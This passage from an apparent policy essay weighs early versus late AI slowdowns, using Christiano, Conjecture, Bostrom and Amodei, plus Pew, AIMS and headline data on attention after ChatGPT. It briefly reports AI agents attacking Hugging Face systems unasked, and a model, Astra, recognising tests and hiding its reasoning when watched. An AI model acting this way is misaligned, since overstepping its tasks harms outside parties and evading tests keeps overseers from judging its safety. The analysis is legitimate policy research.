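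The account explains Anthropic's choices better than it explains what governments can do. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before anyone had seen a model like Mythos Preview, and the transparency laws of 2025 also came before it. Legislators can evidently act on forecasts, at least when the demands are modest or when a state legislature is more willing than its governor. Amodei might answer that SB 1047 was the sort of rigid early law he feared. But he would then be objecting to the quality of early rules while conceding that legislators were ready to pass them.

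Waiting for evidence also carries risks, which he partly acknowledges. He worries that the first government actions of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology, and a year is three doublings at the pace assumed above. He expects that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments may then need harsher measures. Yet he advises them not to act too early, and to lay foundations now for a faster response. That advice works if the next danger appears in a mild form first, as hacking did, but much less well if the first clear sign is a catastrophe. In a footnote, he notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage.

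### Developers gain from this view

A company that sells access to models earns money by releasing them, so it benefits if people accept that release makes society safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that learning from practical experience fit well with OpenAI's commercial strategy. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute was harsher, telling Nolan that the approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and part of a wider effort by OpenAI to minimise real government oversight.

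Anthropic's interest is less direct. Until 2026 it asked only for transparency, which also spared it binding rules, and Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei partly as a positioning statement. But the company now asks for a government power to block its own products, which would be a risky request to make merely for appearances. Christiano had no product to sell, though he had encouraged the creation of the testing team whose openness he was defending. He acknowledged that his many arguments for it might look suspicious.

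The argument may still be true, but this is a reason to ask whether the benefits that developers claim for release depend on selling the system.

### Conjecture's reply to Christiano

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. The reply barely covers publishing test results because it came out before his post on sharing information. Conjecture objected that removing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of users knew the technique for a few years, and AI companies began training models to use it only after it became widely known, so its obscurity had slowed progress.

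Christiano gives a different history of the technique. He says several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but it did not spread because few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, keeping quiet about a technique gains little time, since others will find it. But his explanation also implies that limited access to a model can hold back the methods people build on it.

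Conjecture also argued that, because progress is exponential, a small gain now could bring a lethal system significantly closer. Steady exponential growth alone does not support this. If the length of tasks doubles every four months, a discovery that suddenly makes tasks 10 percent longer brings every later milestone forward by about 17 days. The shift would grow only if the discovery also sped up later progress, for instance by attracting investors or making AI better at AI research. That could well happen, but it needs evidence in each case.

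Conjecture had a stronger case when it demanded overwhelming evidence before anyone sped up AI in the name of safety. People gain money and prestige by advancing AI, so convenient arguments for doing so will always be easy to find. Nobody can say in advance which capabilities are safe in which model, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. Christiano rejected Conjecture's standard for information about capabilities. He wrote that keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe, so there is no safe default and people should compare their best estimates. His reply is convincing for test results, from which outsiders learn a lot and builders rather little. The reverse is closer to true for new methods, so the stricter standard makes more sense for them.

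### Informing officials without a general release

Christiano's case for disclosure requires only a demonstration, a test report or a briefing, not a general release. In an early example, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the full GPT-2 model before releasing it. Research partners at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 texts. OpenAI recorded that by August 2019 it had also testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text.

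OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But OpenAI learned about the failures from its own staff's use of the model, so the episode is better evidence for careful trials than for general release.

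In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so. MIRI also objects to the suggestion that companies can gather meaningful evidence about safety only by deploying AI.

General release also does a poor job of showing people the most a system can do. The gap between how most people use AI and what it can do is immense, according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*. A legislator who uses a chatbot to polish speeches won't learn from doing so that the same model can break into a computer network. A half-hour demonstration by a competent tester would teach her more about that danger than a year of ordinary use.

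Supporters of release can still point to weaknesses in demonstrations. Outsiders have to trust whoever runs them, and a company's warnings about its own product sound like advertising. Nolan recalls that some critics dismissed the decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 as a publicity stunt. A system that anyone can try does not raise that suspicion. Independent testers reduce the problem if developers give them enough access. Wide use also reveals failures and applications that no tester thought of.

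A harder problem is that briefings inform officials but not most voters. That may be enough if legislators act on expert advice about national security, but if they act only when constituents complain, even an alarming private demonstration will change little. Disclosure is therefore a better substitute for release when an agency already has the power to act than when a legislature must first grant that power.

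Disclosure also depends on what the developer is willing to reveal. A company can publish flattering results, choose friendly testers or say nothing about an internal failure, while a general release lets customers and rivals find some of what it left out. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported are meant to limit this discretion by requiring companies to report their tests and serious incidents. Amodei presents these laws as what seemed achievable before the dangers were visible, but they also let a government learn about dangerous systems without waiting for a company to sell them.

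## The case for saving the slowdown until later

Christiano guessed that time becomes more valuable as AI gets more capable. If he was right, people who can slow development only once should choose the moment carefully. Supporters of waiting think the best moment is when systems are powerful enough to be worth studying and officials are worried enough to act. They agree that delay is useful, but think a month of it in 2023 was worth much less than a month would be shortly before AI becomes dangerous.

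Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that a pause does more for safety and regulation when AI is more powerful, and especially when it is advancing faster. This was his main reason for not supporting the 2023 open letter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more torn. In October 2023 he wrote that if it were up to him the whole world would pause at once, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would do any good. As a compromise, he favoured company policies that call for a halt if a model becomes too dangerous for the safeguards available.

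Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) lists what may change in "crunch time", the period shortly before companies deploy critical models. Safety researchers will have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments will be more aware of the risk and may already be trying to do something about it. Developers will be able to spend time and money making the critical model safe, which they can't do before it exists. But more people will be competing for influence, and events may move faster. Stein-Perlman adds that many of these advantages depend on people realising they are in crunch time.

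He was less sure whether slowing AI would make its developers and researchers more concerned about risk. On balance he expected it would, because there would be more time for experiments, demonstrations and persuasion. But predicted disasters would also keep failing to happen, and developers might resent whoever had slowed them down. Delaying AI now in the hope that people will be more worried later could therefore have the opposite effect.

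### Bostrom's short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the most detailed model of the timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides the future into the time until AGI is ready to deploy and any pause that people choose to take afterward. In the first period, researchers can study only precursors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, a return to the earlier pace for several years, and very slow progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

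If the decision-maker can also change how soon AGI arrives, the best policy in the model is often to hurry towards AGI and pause once it is reached. In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best policy is to launch after 1.3 years. Saving the slowdown for later then becomes a reason to speed up first, which many people who want a late pause would reject.

That result depends heavily on what Bostrom counts. He considers only people alive today, and assumes that successful AGI would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of a remaining 40. In his simplest comparison, launching at once raises life expectancy if the risk x that everyone dies satisfies

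(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. With so much to gain, waiting is expensive, because people die in the meantime. Someone who also gave weight to future generations would generally accept longer delays. The burst of progress in the model is also a burst of safety research. A legislature doesn't get faster at drafting because a laboratory has a new system to examine, although its members may become more willing to vote.

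### Attention that comes too early

In 2023, after many leading scientists and company heads had signed public warnings, some people working on AI risk worried that their cause had won support too soon. They feared that if dangerous AI was still at least a decade away, the public would see the benefits and some ordinary harms but none of the predicted catastrophes. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Advocates would then find it harder to win support just as dangerous AI approached.

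Bostrom argues that a pause can backfire if it comes too early, because people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. He also warns that if governments ignore calls for a pause and nothing terrible happens, the people who made those calls lose credibility.

Some replied in 2023 that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the worst dangers were decades away, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish. Others answered that impressive products make people stop worrying, because people enjoy using them and see little of the harm that experts feared. The worry that warnings would be discredited was mainly about a decade of slow progress, and progress through 2026 was not slow. The worry still applies to proposals to slow AI early, since a successful slowdown would help create the long, uneventful period in which the warnings look mistaken.

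### What the late pause has to deliver

Some invented numbers show what the argument for waiting requires. Suppose the expected value of a pause is the product of four quantities: the chance that it happens, its length in months, the share of the delay that remains after developers catch up, and the regulatory capacity a government builds per month. One unit of capacity is the amount a government builds in one month of an early pause.

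| | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.5 | p |
| Length in months | 6 | 3 |
| Share of delay that remains | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Capacity built per month | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value | 1.5 | 9.6 × p |

A late pause that was certain to happen would be worth 9.6, compared with 1.5 for the early one. The late pause is therefore better if its chance of happening exceeds 1.5/9.6, or about 16 percent.

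The most disputed input is the fourfold increase in capacity built per month, because it assumes that officials will be alert and know what to do. If they build only twice as much per month as before, the late pause needs about a 31 percent chance of happening to match the early one. If they build no more than before, it needs a 63 percent chance. If the crisis halves what they build, the early pause is better even when the late one is certain. Some supporters of waiting have guessed that a year of access to advanced systems is worth ten earlier years, but they were talking about safety research.

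The figures for how much of the delay remains are also open to question. Developers had a lot of room to catch up in 2023, when one estimate put the final training run of a large language model at about $40 million and the biggest technology companies were worth around a trillion dollars. By 2026 the largest runs used more than 100,000 chips for months, so a pause would probably leave developers less spare money and hardware to catch up with. But if AI systems kept discovering better training methods during a late pause, developers could recover far more than a fifth of the delay.

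The comparison also assumes that society gets only one pause. If society can attempt both an early and a late pause, the early attempt does harm only if it makes the late pause less likely. With these figures, the early attempt is still worth making unless it reduces the chance of a late pause by more than 16 percentage points.

Stein-Perlman thought that slowing AI now mostly does not reduce how much it can be slowed later. A working government system for slowing dangerous AI would make similar systems more likely in future. He made an exception for the leading companies' head start, which can be used only once. A ceiling on the size of training runs would use it up, whereas a higher price for computing power would slow everyone about equally. The early pause that is fairest to smaller developers may therefore leave the leaders the least room to slow down later.

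### Promises to stop when it becomes dangerous

A conditional slowdown, like the safety checkpoints described earlier, doesn't require anyone to pick a date. Promising one requires little of a company at first, so the company can do it while the danger is still hypothetical. But it may change its mind as the condition gets closer to being met.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, by Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, describes a similar exception at OpenAI, which changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival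 released a high-risk system without them.

These exceptions are understandable because a company takes a risk by stopping alone, but they apply when competition is closest, which may also be when stopping matters most. An early voluntary promise therefore seems to do little to make a late pause more likely. A law binding every developer would remove the reason for the exceptions, though legislators would have to pass it before it was needed.

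### The employees' letter

In July 2026, shortly after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,300 signatories, drawn from every US company at the frontier, according to Tim Fist and Saif Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

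Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow progress is a good way to address the risk. They are uncertain about all this, but want the government to take steps now that it would not regret if the danger proved exaggerated. They think that with enough preparation, society might manage automated research while AI advanced faster than it does today.

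Like Barnett and Scher's proposal to prepare the means of a halt early, this is better than just postponing the decision. It also asks less of officials, who need only agree that they might one day want the means to slow AI development. But the wording that made it easy to sign left a good deal unsettled, because someone can support creating those means without ever agreeing to use them. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, Axios reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that the industry "may have to" pace development so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels".

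### Amodei decides that the time has come

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him by September that it was time for a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

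He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that none of these steps meant halting training.

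Amodei's explanation of the timing closely follows the case for waiting. He thought the earlier proposals to slow down, made from 2023 on, made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of those years could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers learn a great deal from current models. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

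That is a good argument about alignment research, but it is weaker on policy. In 2023 governments could have started to track computing power, hire technical staff or set up an auditing system without any agents to study. They had less reason to act then, but they would have finished sooner. If a law takes 40 months, as in the earlier example, a bill proposed in September 2026 would take effect in January 2030, and an extra year or two would not cover that delay. Amodei recognizes this difficulty in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. A government that waits for the months when a slowdown is most valuable may therefore have to leave much of the work to the companies it meant to regulate.

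### More money and power at stake

Waiting also gives developers more to lose from a slowdown. A pause in 2023 would have cost them far less revenue and disappointed far fewer investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the companies in it should set its pace.

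Governments also have more at stake. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If leaders on both sides already see AI as a source of national power, more capable systems may harden their positions.

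The usual reply is that the will to restrain AI may grow as well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that it could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that societies with enough political will have made efforts this large before. Governments could also still restrict chip supply. There was some movement in 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, and that two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

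Alberto adds that two American companies are so far ahead that the West could slow down without losing its lead. If so, the leading companies can wait a little longer before slowing. But a competitor can erode that lead if the slowdown begins too late, and nobody has shown that political will grows faster than the money and power at stake.

### No agreed signal

People who favour a late pause still need to know when to start it, and the tests they would rely on are getting less reliable. OpenAI's Astra could often recognise a test, and Rodriguez adds that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Supporters of waiting seldom say whether they would pause only when a model is proven dangerous or whenever it has not been proven safe. A result like Astra's would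 trigger a pause only under the second rule.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also leaves the question open. He wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for them. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out, or why he would then stop.

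One answer is to decide in advance how to respond to evidence, without setting a date. Bostrom models a developer who runs a new test each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests as often as its risk implies, which would not hold for a system that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

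Another answer is an automatic delay. Amodei suggests that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and that an agency could extend the period. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, though they would need a test for "much more capable". If capabilities double every four months, the wait would last half to three quarters of a doubling period. It would delay progress by less than that, because people and older models could continue the research.

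### A half-alert government

The case for waiting depends on governments becoming safer as they become more alert. Some writers on AI strategy think that a partly alert government is less safe than either an unaware or a fully alert one, and call this dip in safety the "AGI awakeness valley of doom".

A government that barely thinks about superintelligence may still slow AI for ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, harm to children or deepfakes. A government that fully understands superintelligence may conclude that nobody can control it, including the country that builds it, and seek an agreement with its rivals. A government between these two has noticed how much power AI could confer but sees the main danger as another country getting it first. It is likely to race, and a national emergency makes it easier to override objections. Even governments that understand a technology's dangers can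 fail to agree on how to control it, as happened with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control.

This argument casts doubt on the timing model's fourfold figure. Alert officials might build more capacity each month, but it could be capacity to speed up AI or control who gets it, and for safety the figure could even be negative. The American government showed signs of both in 2026. By late July the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and choosing who could have them, with few rules and little transparency, according to Fortune. Yet in September the president refused to slow their development.

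The valley is not inevitable. Advocates can distinguish the general contest over technology from the race to build superintelligence, so that a politician can want to win the first and stop the second. They can also prepare for a warning shot by explaining beforehand why the AI itself is the threat. Otherwise, people may blame terrorists or China. National security concerns have sometimes led to restraint, as in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. But that restraint was fragile, and within about a decade President Reagan was promoting a missile shield in space.

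Whether to wait therefore depends partly on how well a government is likely to understand the danger. If it will probably come to understand the danger fully, the slowdown is better saved for later. If it will probably understand only part of it, the best chance to slow AI may come while officials still think of AI as a problem of jobs and consumer protection.

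## How public attention changed after ChatGPT

People who want to delay a slowdown until later expect the public and officials to become more alert as AI improves. Supporters of the visibility argument add that people have to see the systems first. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-documented test of both expectations, because pollsters were already asking Americans about AI and researchers could collect headlines and social-media posts from before and after the launch. Attention rose sharply, but the evidence on whether people became more concerned about risk is harder to interpret, and there is hardly any evidence on whether AI became a higher political priority.

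### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020. The model could already write fluent text on almost any subject, but most people had no easy way to try it. Comparing it with ChatGPT therefore gives a rough idea of what changes when a capable language model becomes available to everyone.

Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, collected English-language posts that named a generative AI tool between January 2019 and 26 March 2023. They left out retweets, accounts that looked automated and product names that had other common meanings. That left about three million posts from 1.1 million users. Dividing their count for each tool by the number of days since its release gives these averages:

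| Tool | Release | Posts | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| Midjourney | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 940 |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 18,900 |

ChatGPT drew more than sixty times as many posts a day as GPT-3. GPT-3's average covers almost three years, which would hide any burst of interest at its launch, while ChatGPT's covers only 117 days. But even if every post about GPT-3 had appeared in its first 117 days, it would have averaged about 2,000 a day, less than a seventh of ChatGPT's average.

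Public access explains only part of the difference. The image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were open to the public in 2022 and drew about four times as many posts a day as GPT-3, but only a fifteenth as many as ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also free and easy to talk to, and OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings, which made it more helpful than GPT-3. Not every later chatbot drew much attention. Microsoft's Bing Chat averaged fewer than 400 posts a day in its first month, though many users probably just called it Bing. A general release seems to make great public attention possible without guaranteeing it.

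Interest also spread well beyond the technology industry. Miyazaki and colleagues inferred Twitter users' occupations from their profiles, then compared each occupation's share of the people posting about generative AI with its share of a random sample of users. Most of the 30 occupations were overrepresented, including lawyers, teachers and salespeople, and only streamers were underrepresented.

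### Pew's surveys

The Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel by randomly sampling home addresses, has the longest series of comparable American polls. To measure attention, it asks people whether they have heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. Another question, which is closer to measuring concern about risk, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The results, in percentages of US adults, come from Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), and Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

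| Survey | Heard a lot | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 26 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 33 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 50 | 38 | 10 |

Pew surveyed 11,004 people on 12–18 December 2022, 11,201 around the start of August 2023 and 5,023 in June 2025. These samples are too large for chance to explain a 14-point rise in concern, but the small changes after 2023 may be due to chance. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than AI, so that year's figures are slightly less comparable.

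Concern about AI rose at first, but it did not keep rising as people heard more about AI. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points and the share who were mostly concerned rose by 14. Over the next two years, the share who had heard a lot rose by another 14 points, while the share who were mostly concerned fell by 2. Concern was still at 52 percent in June 2026.

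Most of the change in 2023 came from people with mixed feelings. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, while the share who were mostly excited fell by 5. Because respondents reported which feeling was stronger, someone could also move into the concerned group by becoming less excited, even if their concern hadn't grown.

Greater awareness does not account for the rise either. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* gives separate figures according to how much people had heard. In December 2022, 31 percent of those who had heard a lot were mostly concerned, compared with 39 percent of those who had heard a little. The overall result implies about 46 percent among those who had heard nothing. Suppose people in each group had stayed as concerned as they were, and only the sizes of the groups had changed.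 Concern in August 2023 would then have been

(0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46) / 0.99 ≈ 37 percent

instead of 52. (The three shares add up to 0.99 because of rounding.) Concern in fact rose to 47 percent among people who had heard a lot and to 58 percent among those who had heard a little. So either what people were hearing had become more worrying, or the people who had recently started paying attention were more worried than those who had been paying attention all along.

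Age further complicates the link between attention and concern. Adults under 30 have heard the most about AI. By 2025, 62 percent of them had heard a lot about it, up from a third in 2022, while the figure for those aged 65 and over was 32 percent. Yet in 2023 only 42 percent of the under-30s were mostly concerned, compared with 61 percent of the oldest group. But in 2025 Kennedy and colleagues found that 61 percent of under-30s expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of the oldest group.

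### The Sentience Institute's surveys

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks mainly about AIs that might have feelings, but also how threatened people feel by AI and how often they come across stories and news about it. Its early waves took place before and after ChatGPT's launch. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) covers 1,232 US adults surveyed in 2021. The institute surveyed another 1,169 in April and May 2023.

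Most of what Americans believed about AI changed little after ChatGPT's release. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 answers and combined scores with those from 2021. Only nine differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The nine included the two measures most relevant to this question. People felt more threatened by AI and reported seeing more material about it, which supports Pew's finding that attention and worry both rose. Respondents were also more inclined to believe that existing AIs can think analytically.

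Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023. In the third survey wave, in November and December 2024, it was 66 percent among 1,099 people (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). With samples of this size, the difference between two waves has a standard error of about two points, so the 4-point rise across ChatGPT's launch could be partly sampling error, while the 8-point rise over three years probably isn't. Pauketat and colleagues still advise caution about inferring trends from so few waves.

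Many of these opinions seem to have rested on little direct experience with AI. In the third wave, two years after ChatGPT came out, only 29 percent of respondents said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48 percent reported none of the experiences on a list that also included reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with a friend. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a week rose only from 56 percent in December 2022 to 62 percent in June 2025. People are bad at judging how often they use AI, because it also runs spam filters and playlists. But the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 21 points over the same period, so talk about AI seems to have grown much faster than people's sense of using it.

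### Does familiarity calm people?

Some people who feared in 2023 that AI risk had won support too early also expected enjoyable products to make the public stop worrying. Comparisons between groups give this some support. Pauketat and colleagues also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 64 percent had talked with an AI, and they saw lower risks from AI than the representative sample did. On Twitter, people in occupations more exposed to AI wrote about it more favourably. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge possible developments in AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did.

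People who like a technology are more likely to use or study it, so these findings don't prove that using AI reassures people. In the Prolific comparison, experience with AI and demographic differences did not reliably explain why the two samples disagreed. Research by Lee and others, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. If familiarity does reassure people on balance, a general release would draw more attention to AI across the population while making regular users less worried, and regular users are probably the voters who think about AI most.

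### Political priority

People answering Pew's trend questions or AIMS did not rank AI against prices, health care or immigration. The closest result is from a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses as a benchmark. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not have to say what should get lower priority. YouGov also ran the poll eight months after ChatGPT's launch, so it can't be used to measure how opinion changed. In a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement.

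In 2025, 57 percent of Pew's respondents rated the risks of AI to society as high. When Pew asked them why, they most often mentioned AI weakening human skills and connections. According to research that Brauner and colleagues cite, most Americans worry more about concrete problems such as losing jobs than about extinction. Yet when Pew reported the 14-point rise in concern, TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* noted that few people expected AI to have a significant effect on their own jobs. A legislator responding to these voters would have had more reason to protect schools, children and privacy than to restrict the training of frontier models.

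In June 2025 Pew Research Center found similar concern about AI in both parties, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited. That may make legislation easier to pass, because neither party has to oppose it as the other's issue, but neither party gains an obvious advantage by campaigning on AI.

### Headlines before and after

Newspapers reacted more quickly than the public. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo counted online headlines about AI in one national and one regional newspaper from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The count covered 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's launch in the middle. There were 273 headlines before the launch and 1,409 after it, just over five times as many.

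The number of headlines rose every month after November, from 44 that month to 446 in May. Unlike an ordinary news story, which soon fades, this one was still growing six months later, perhaps because new models, lawsuits, warnings and hearings kept adding to it. Growth varied a lot between papers. Münchner Merkur, a regional German paper that had hardly covered AI, published nearly 38 times as many headlines about it after the launch as before. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper that already covered AI regularly, only doubled its number.

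Sanguinetti and Palomo measured tone with automated sentiment analysis and an "AI anxiety" index of their own. After ChatGPT's launch, the measure of positive feeling fell by 26 percent and the measure of negative feeling rose by 59 percent. But positive headlines clearly outnumbered negative ones both before and after.

The index is meant to measure how strongly a headline presents AI as an alien force beyond human control. It combines nine features, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it performs human actions, whether the headline refers to the future or to uncertainty, and whether it mentions a danger such as AI replacing people. Sanguinetti and Palomo used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the nine features to three components, then scaled their sum from 0 to 10. The index rose by 11 percent overall, with a 61 percent rise in the regional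 papers and a 7 percent fall in the national ones. Headlines also tended to become more anxious in the papers whose coverage grew fastest, which Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute to newsrooms' inexperience with the subject.

The count of headlines is much stronger evidence than the change in anxiety, because the index is a weak measure of risk concern. Several of its features, such as pronouns and easy words, are signs of clickbait, and these were among the features that increased in the national papers. The features also fit together poorly, with an internal reliability of 0.59, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some regional papers ran so few headlines before the launch that a handful of stories could change their scores.

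Other studies of the press also found more curiosity than alarm. Sanguinetti's (2025) review of the research concluded that media portrayals of AI were mostly positive and speculative. Roe and Perkins's *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* examined 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that journalists alternated between promise and danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* followed *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes both GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It found fascination with ChatGPT alongside more critical reporting than the researchers had expected.

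### Twitter and Weibo

Attention grew without much alarm on Twitter too. Miyazaki and colleagues found that posts about generative AI were generally positive, especially when people were just playing with ChatGPT and sharing the results. Illustrators were the exception and the angriest group, because companies were already training image generators on artists' work without permission. Interest in AI overall also jumped after the launch, but the topic that grew most was cryptocurrency, and the posts about it were cheerful. A legislator reading these posts would have found mostly excitement and few demands for policy.

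In China, users had to get around restrictions to use ChatGPT. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) found 145,219 posts about it from its first five months on Weibo, China's largest microblogging site. They found only 25,462 posts over fourteen months about Ernie Bot, a similar product from the Chinese company Baidu. ChatGPT therefore drew about 16 times as many posts per month as Ernie Bot.

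This fits poorly with the simplest version of the visibility argument. People who could not easily use ChatGPT still talked about it constantly, relying on news reports, videos and screenshots. The release still mattered, because someone needed access to make the screenshots, but it did not have to reach everyone whose attention it attracted. Governments may likewise pay attention to systems that are available only abroad.

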